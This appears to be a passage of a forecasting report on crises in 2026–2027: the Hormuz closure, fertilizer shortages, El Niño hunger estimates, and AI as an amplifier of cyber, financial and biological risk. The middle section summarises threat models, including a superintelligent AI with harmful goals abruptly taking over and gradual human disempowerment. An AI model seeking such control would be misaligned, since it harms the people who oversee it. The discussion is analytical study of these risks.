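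Much depends on when the strait reopens. The IMF assumes it will reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will broadly return to normal by October 2027. In April 2026 it expected the disruption to fade within about three months, but in October 2026 it expected the strait to stay closed for another five. The expected end therefore moved back by more than the six months between the forecasts. Two forecasts are too few to establish a trend, but they give planners reason to consider a reopening later than March.

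### A large harvest in 2026 and the danger in 2027

The forecast of a near-record cereal harvest in 2026 is compatible with the warnings of hunger in 2027, partly because a fertilizer shortage affects harvests after a delay. Farmers in the northern hemisphere had sown their winter wheat before the war, and many had probably already bought fertilizer for the spring. A long shortage would have a much larger effect on crops planted in late 2026 and 2027.

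A world total also says little about the farmers who are most exposed. In an invented example, the yield of a field in tonnes per hectare depends on *N*, the kilograms of nitrogen that the farmer applies:

yield = 3 + 0.04N − N²/7,500

A wealthy farmer applies 150 kilograms of nitrogen and harvests 6 tonnes of grain. Cutting the nitrogen by a fifth reduces the yield by only 2 percent, because the last kilograms add very little. A poor farmer applies 30 kilograms and harvests 4.08 tonnes, and the same cut reduces that yield by almost 5 percent. If the large grain exporters are mostly like the wealthy farmer, the world can harvest nearly as much as before while poor households lose grain they would have eaten.

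Together, El Niño and the fertilizer shortage could reduce crop yields by less than the sum of their separate effects. If drought limits the poor farmer's field to 3.5 tonnes however much nitrogen it gets, the drought alone reduces the harvest by 0.58 tonnes and the fertilizer cut alone reduces it by 0.20. Both together reduce it by 0.58 tonnes, about 75 percent of the sum, because nitrogen is of little use to a crop without water. The two shocks are more likely to reinforce each other in their effect on prices, because drought in one region raises demand for grain from regions with adequate rain, where the lack of fertilizer does reduce yields. Forecasters should therefore estimate the effects on yields and prices separately instead of applying one multiplier to both.

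Grain left over from 2026 will also soften the effect of a poor harvest in 2027, but only for countries that can pay for it. An importer with a weaker currency and a higher fuel bill may be unable to afford grain that is plentiful elsewhere. This is one reason hunger can rise even when the world harvest is large.

The most prominent estimate of the danger comes from WFP's *World Food Programme ramps up preparedness and response plans*, published in August. Its headline says that El Niño threatens to push "tens of millions" of people into acute hunger, and Reuters gives the figure as 49 million. The *Global Report on Food Crises* counted 266 million people in acute food insecurity in 47 countries in 2025. Another 49 million in those countries would raise the total by 18 percent, to 315 million.

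That total would still not show whether WFP was right, because WFP estimated only the effect of El Niño. If El Niño adds 49 million people and peace elsewhere removes 30 million, the total will rise by only 19 million even though the estimate was correct. The total could also rise by 49 million because of expensive fuel and fertilizer while El Niño did little. WFP would make its estimate much easier to check by publishing a forecast for each country with and without El Niño. An evaluator could then compare the countries where the rains failed with those where they did not.

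WFP's 2020 warning implied an increase more than six times as large as the later count showed, which is a reason to start with an estimate below 49 million. That reason is weaker this time because the physical cause is better understood than the economic effects of a new pandemic were, and because crops are already failing in some of the places where forecasters expected drought.

Early aid could make the estimate of 49 million look too high. WFP's *Bracing for El Niño* describes a June appeal, made before El Niño was under way, in which WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) asked donors for money to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries. By August, WFP and its partners were expanding their work in eight countries, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening El Niño to Push 49 Million More People Into Acute Hunger* (2026). Even if donors funded the whole appeal and the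 aid kept all 8.8 million people out of acute hunger, that would account for less than a fifth of the 49 million. A much larger shortfall would need another explanation, such as better rain, other aid or an estimate that was too high from the start.

El Niño peaks while crops are growing in southern Africa. Farmers there harvest around April and May, and hunger after a poor harvest tends to be worst early the following year, so some of the harm from this El Niño may not appear until the first months of 2028. Anyone who judges WFP's estimate by the count for 2026, or even 2027, could wrongly call it a false alarm.

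### Three questions for 2027

Each of the following questions can have a clear answer by the end of 2027 or within a few days of it. The first concerns the assumption on which the IMF's forecasts depend most:

> Will the average number of ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz each day in April 2027 be at least half the January 2026 average, according to the IMF's PortWatch service?

The threshold is low because ships in the strait sometimes turn off their transponders, and the World Bank warns that jamming may distort recent traffic data. A partial reopening should still be large enough to show up in the data. The IMF's April assumption failed and the date has already slipped, so even odds are probably a better starting point than the near-certainty a reader might infer from a baseline.

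The second question tests whether the fertilizer shortage and El Niño together reduce the world's grain supply:

> Will the last FAO Cereal Supply and Demand Brief published in 2027 show lower world cereal production for 2027 than for 2026?

World cereal production has fallen in roughly one year in three since 2010. A fall should be more likely after an unusually large harvest, because the next harvest is likely to be closer to the trend. Less fertilizer and a strong El Niño should raise the chance further. An estimate somewhat above 50 percent seems reasonable. A fall in production would not show which of these factors caused it, so a scorer should also record fertilizer use and rainfall in the main producing countries.

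The third question is about a joint event in Zambia, which went through a similar drought in 2024:

> Will Zambia's first official estimate of its 2027 maize harvest be at least 25 percent below its first estimate for 2026, and will annual inflation in December 2027 be at least 3 percentage points higher than in December 2026?

If the government publishes no harvest estimate by the end of 2027, the question is void. Suppose a forecaster gives the poor harvest a 50 percent chance and the rise in inflation a 35 percent chance, and thinks the rise is 50 percent likely if the harvest is poor. The joint probability is then 25 percent, compared with 17.5 percent if the two were independent. These figures imply a 20 percent chance that inflation rises that much after a better harvest. Expensive fuel could cause such a rise by itself, so the forecaster should revise the 20 percent as well as the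 joint probability if the strait stays closed past March.

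## Forecasting AI as an amplifier of other crises

AI investment helped sustain world growth in 2026, but AI can also make other crises more likely or more harmful. In the formula from the bridge example, risk is the product of a causal factor, vulnerability and exposure, and AI can affect all three. It can help criminals launch more cyberattacks, leave institutions less able to cope with them, and put more essential services within attackers' reach. If AI raised each factor by 30 percent, the risk would more than double.

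Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are already building AI into its core functions faster than they can guard against the risks.

### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways that AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In the *decisive* version, a superintelligent system with harmful goals abruptly takes over. In the *accumulative* version, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken societies until an event they would once have survived causes a collapse. AI may also cause that final event.

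Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too distracted to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

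It is easy to overestimate the probability of a detailed story like this one. If a story has six steps, each 50 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, its overall probability is 1.6 percent. The accumulative hypothesis is more likely than any one story because many sequences would fit it, but that also makes it hard to test. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that the process is too complex to predict by arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor for critical thresholds and early warning signs. That is sensible, but nobody has yet specified where the thresholds lie, and the mixed record of warning signs in lakes, climate and markets suggests that many alarms would be false.

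In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no trigger. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. If AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue already tend to answer less to their citizens, and a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might do the same. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not.

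Kulveit and colleagues also expect each system to weaken the others. Companies could use profits from AI to influence laws, and the new laws could increase their profits. Even a remedy such as state support for people who have lost their jobs could shift the problem elsewhere, because they would depend more on a state that depends less on them.

This account is easier to turn into forecasts because Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. A forecaster could ask whether that share will fall below 55 percent by 2032. A fall would support only the first step of the argument. It could have causes other than AI, and it would not show that governments had stopped serving their citizens.

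### The objection that societies push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that restrains it, and that people in them drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and differences between countries to slow or redirect the process. Drezner made much the same objection to the idea of a polycrisis, and the world economy's response to the oil shock of 2026 gives the objection some support.

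The criticism is not entirely fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that companies' growing wealth would help them sway the governments and public opinion that might resist. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Both consider resistance and expect it to fail. Neither estimates how strong the resistance would be, so a forecaster cannot tell whether the process would continue or stall.

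Jedlička's argument isn't wholly reassuring either, because it allows that expecting very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI arrives, just as a false rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Forecasters therefore need to predict the public reaction to AI separately, and that reaction could make matters better or worse.

Kasirzadeh's story relies on AI manipulation to destroy public trust, and one earlier scenario provides weak evidence about that step. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a detailed scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that its technical forecasts mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo had expected a surge of AI propaganda, but it was smaller than he feared, and he now thinks he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views.

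### AI borrowing and the risk of a market fall

Officials are watching the financial channel most closely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Trouble at either firm then quickly hurts the other. The Bank thinks such ties make stress in one area more likely to spread, and several weaknesses more likely to cause trouble at once. The IMF's October outlook also lists a fall in AI shares as a risk to growth.

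Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

The sum is large but equals only about 1 percent of American GDP. Greenwood and colleagues' "red zone" requires debt growth of about 9 percent of GDP over three years, and AI bonds alone would fall far short of that. They could still push a country past the threshold by adding to other borrowing, and the AI total excludes loans from private funds. A forecaster should therefore check the growth of all business debt before giving the AI total much weight.

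A continued AI boom could hurt an indebted country, as could a crash. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be raising interest rates around the world by increasing the demand for capital. If so, a country that has to refinance its debt would pay more while the boom lasted. If AI shares then fell sharply, nervous investors might also sell the bonds of poorer countries.

The damage so far has been slight. Investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings swung repeatedly in the second half of 2026, and the Bank found that some of the resulting price moves grew within individual markets but spread little between them. This shows that the financial system can absorb moderate shocks, but it is only weak evidence of how the system would handle a large one. The Bank gives no probability for its warning in its summary, so nobody will be able to score it.

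### More cyberattacks through old weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes AI as an amplifier in almost exactly the sense used here. Its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient and to let them operate on a larger scale. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means 80 to 90 percent, so this is closer to a probability forecast than most official warnings. However, it doesn't specify how much speed or scale would have to increase for the forecast to count as correct.

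On 3 November 2026 the centre's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number that attackers exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

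The rise had begun in September, before the warning, so the warning did not forecast its start. Neither statement includes a count. Like the food security agencies, the NCSC grades its own warnings. Some of the increase could come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

The NCSC's most useful finding for a forecaster is that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no abilities that were previously out of their reach. If AI mostly increases the number of attacks, the harm depends heavily on how many organisations have not fixed known flaws. If an organisation faces 10 serious attacks a year, each with a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If AI doubles the number of attacks, that chance rises to 18 percent. But if the organisation also fixes its known flaws, and this cuts each attack's chance of success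 to 0.2 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 4 percent despite the extra attacks.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years, or by about November 2028. As worded, a single failed attempt by someone using an AI tool could make the warning true. A more useful question would be whether an attack will cut electricity or water to at least 100,000 homes for a day, with a named body to decide whether AI played a substantial part.

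### Forecasts of biological risk

For biological risk, researchers have asked forecasters for the kind of probabilities that are missing from the other two channels. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers under several conditions.

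| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

By the experts' estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk. The generalists gave similar answers about the effect of AI's abilities. These are informed estimates, and one year's outcome will hardly test them. Even if the risk is 1.5 percent, there is a 98.5 percent chance that 2028 will pass without such an epidemic.

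The first two rows are consistent only if the experts thought AI was unlikely to gain the troubleshooting ability soon. A 20 percent chance of it would account for the full 0.3 percent (0.2 × 1.5), leaving no risk in a world without it. Most participants did think it unlikely, and expected it after 2030. But working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, FRI found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists on the test in April 2025, at least five years earlier than forecast.

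FRI surveyed 77 forecasters a few months later, and their median estimate of the risk was still 0.3 percent, rather than the roughly 1.5 percent one might have expected. The comparison is imperfect because more than a third of the second group were superforecasters, and some of the group may not have heard about o3's result. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, but that should have raised the estimate. It seems likely that some people overstate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds, or that passing the test seemed less alarming once a model had done it.

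The second survey also tested how well forecasters understood the link between AI's knowledge and people's ability to use it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts with a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use mid-2025 AI models.

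| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The results rule out the forecast of 27 percent, but with so few successes, the true rate with AI could be as high as about 13 percent. AI could therefore have doubled novices' chances without the trial detecting it. Today's models are also much stronger than those in the trial.

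After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if a new trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, and the median estimate was then 0.7 percent. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. They predicted a success rate with AI of only 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

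Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. These errors push an overall risk estimate in opposite directions, so the estimate could look stable, or even turn out right, while both of its parts were badly wrong.

### The record of forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters' errors about AI extend beyond the virology test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

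| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
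| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Solution announced in September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None | None |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged test scores near zero. He argues that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, because both double the score. Someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect the next gain to be small too.

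Even forecasters who knew about these errors kept making them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September.

Moving AI forecasts moderately earlier and widening their ranges seems more defensible than moving every forecast several years earlier. Most of Todd's examples reflect the same acceleration, so they are closer to one surprise than to five, and the next surprise could be a slowdown. Most forecasters were also right that capable AI would not quickly transform the whole economy (last row of the table). Together with the laboratory trial and the smaller than expected wave of propaganda, this suggests that forecasters of AI-driven crises should expect abilities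 to arrive early but shouldn't assume that the consequences will follow at once. Cyberattacks may be an exception, since an attacker needs no permission, laboratory or reorganised workplace to use a new tool.

### A worked example: a port and a grain reserve

Suppose a country imports much of its maize through one port, and a forecaster wants to know how much AI adds to the chance of a food price spike there between October 2027 and March 2028. It helps to ask separately about AI progress, the state of the stressor and the link between them.

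> *AI progress:* By 1 October 2027, will a freely downloadable model match the best score that any model had on 1 December 2026 on a named public test of hacking skill? (60 percent)
>
> *State of the stressor:* On 1 October 2027, will the public grain reserve cover less than two months of consumption? (30 percent)
>
> *Link from AI to the port:* Will a cyberattack close the port for at least a week between October and March? (4 percent if such a model exists, 2 percent if not)
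>
> *Link from the port to prices:* Will the price of maize rise by at least 30 percent in those six months? (See the table)

Forecasters have no long record to draw on for the port estimates, but the base rate isn't zero. In 2023, a cyberattack stopped container handling at the Japanese port of Nagoya for more than two days.

| Grain reserve | Chance of a price spike if the port closes | Chance if it stays open |
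|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 30% |
| Ample | 20% | 5% |

The overall chance that an attack closes the port is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.2 percent. If AI progress and the reserve are unrelated, the chance of a price spike is 13.3 percent. That chance rises only to 13.5 percent if the powerful free model exists and falls to 13.0 percent if it doesn't. It rises to 31.6 percent if the reserve is low and falls to 5.5 percent if the reserve is ample.

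These results depend on invented numbers, but the forecaster can vary them to see which ones matter. If the model raised the chance of closure to 20 percent instead of 4 percent, the chance of a spike with the model would be 17.6 percent. That is a real increase over 13.0 percent, but the reserve still matters more. In this example, someone with a week to improve the forecast should spend most of it on the reserve, even if the AI question attracts more attention.

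The answers about AI progress and the reserve will be known on 1 October, but the link from AI to the port is far harder to test. Across 200 similar ports, a 2 percent chance of closure would produce about 4 closures and a 4 percent chance about 8, a difference that luck could easily hide. If many ports ran the same software, one flaw might close several at once, which would weaken the evidence further. A scorer would learn more by also recording attacks that stop work for a few hours.

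### Which lessons carry over from food, climate and finance

Forecasts of AI also need a simple standard for comparison. A persistence forecast is hard to beat for hunger but would do terribly for AI test scores. A better standard is to assume that the recent trend will continue. According to Todd, extending the faster trend since 2024 would have beaten many of the forecasts he scored.

The record of financial crises suggests that forecasters should ask about a span of years. They may be able to say that AI borrowing has made a crash more likely by 2029 without knowing whether it will come in 2027. Climate modeling suggests that they should also account for causes that several risks share. The Bank of England points out that common technologies and providers link financial firms, so an analyst could estimate each bank's risk correctly and still badly underestimate the chance that many fail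 to operate on the same day.

AI's effects on the three channels are also linked. Rapid progress may help attackers, but it probably makes disappointing profits less likely. A forecaster who assumes both the fastest imaginable progress and a crash caused by disappointing AI profits is therefore combining two different futures in one forecast.

Past records are less useful for forecasting AI's effects because AI changes quickly. Evaluators could pool a decade of food security projections because hunger in 2019 had much the same causes as hunger in 2009. The laboratory trial tested models that were out of date within months, and any measured link between AI's abilities and real harm may become outdated as quickly. Past records are also less useful because defenders use AI too, so the link may weaken as well as strengthen.

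The other is that attackers choose their targets. A criminal who wants a ransom may wait until a port urgently needs to stay open, whereas a drought strikes regardless of how much grain a district has. In the worked example, if the chance of closure doubled when the reserve was low, the chance of a price spike with a low reserve would rise from 31.6 to 33.2 percent. This change is small, but it would be larger where attacks are common.

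### Better forecasts or more resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and must become central. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They also expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which would leave some time to prepare.

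The description "most neglected" may already be a little out of date. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But that is about a twelfth of what the largest cloud companies are borrowing for AI in 2026 alone, and the pledge still has to be turned into working backup systems.

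A simple calculation shows when resilience is a better investment than forecasting. Suppose that paper procedures and spare equipment costing $1 million would keep the invented port open through an attack, and that a closure would cost the country $100 million. These measures are worth buying if the chance of a closure is above 1 percent. The estimated chance was 4 percent with the powerful free model and 2 percent without it, so the country should buy them either way, and a better forecast of AI progress would not change the decision. If the measures cost $3 million, the break-even chance would be 3 percent and the decision would depend on the forecast.

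The case for resilience is stronger when one measure protects against many stressors. If a low reserve causes prices to jump, filling it would cut the chance of a spike in the worked example from 13.3 to 5.5 percent, while preventing every cyberattack on the port would cut it only to 12.5 percent. A full reserve would also help after a drought or a war, so the country wouldn't need to know which of them is coming.

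Forecasts remain useful for choosing among expensive measures. By the experts' figures, if AI had greatly helped non-experts, the biological safeguards would lower the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. That would save an average of at least 850 lives a year. A government could compare this benefit with the cost of screening orders, even if it trusted the figures only to within a factor of five.

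AI may also improve the forecasts, as it has for weather. But Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI is now studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. Nobody can replay a failed harvest or a cyberattack, so success in the game would only partly settle whether AI systems understand the links between real crises.

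Resilience also has limits. Spare equipment can keep a port open, but it would do nothing about the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and a government that became the main source of people's income might make that loss worse. There is no equivalent of a grain reserve for this danger, and they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Tracking labour's share of income and similar measures is therefore worth the modest cost even if the early forecasts are poor, because a slow loss of influence would be easier to reverse while people still had some.
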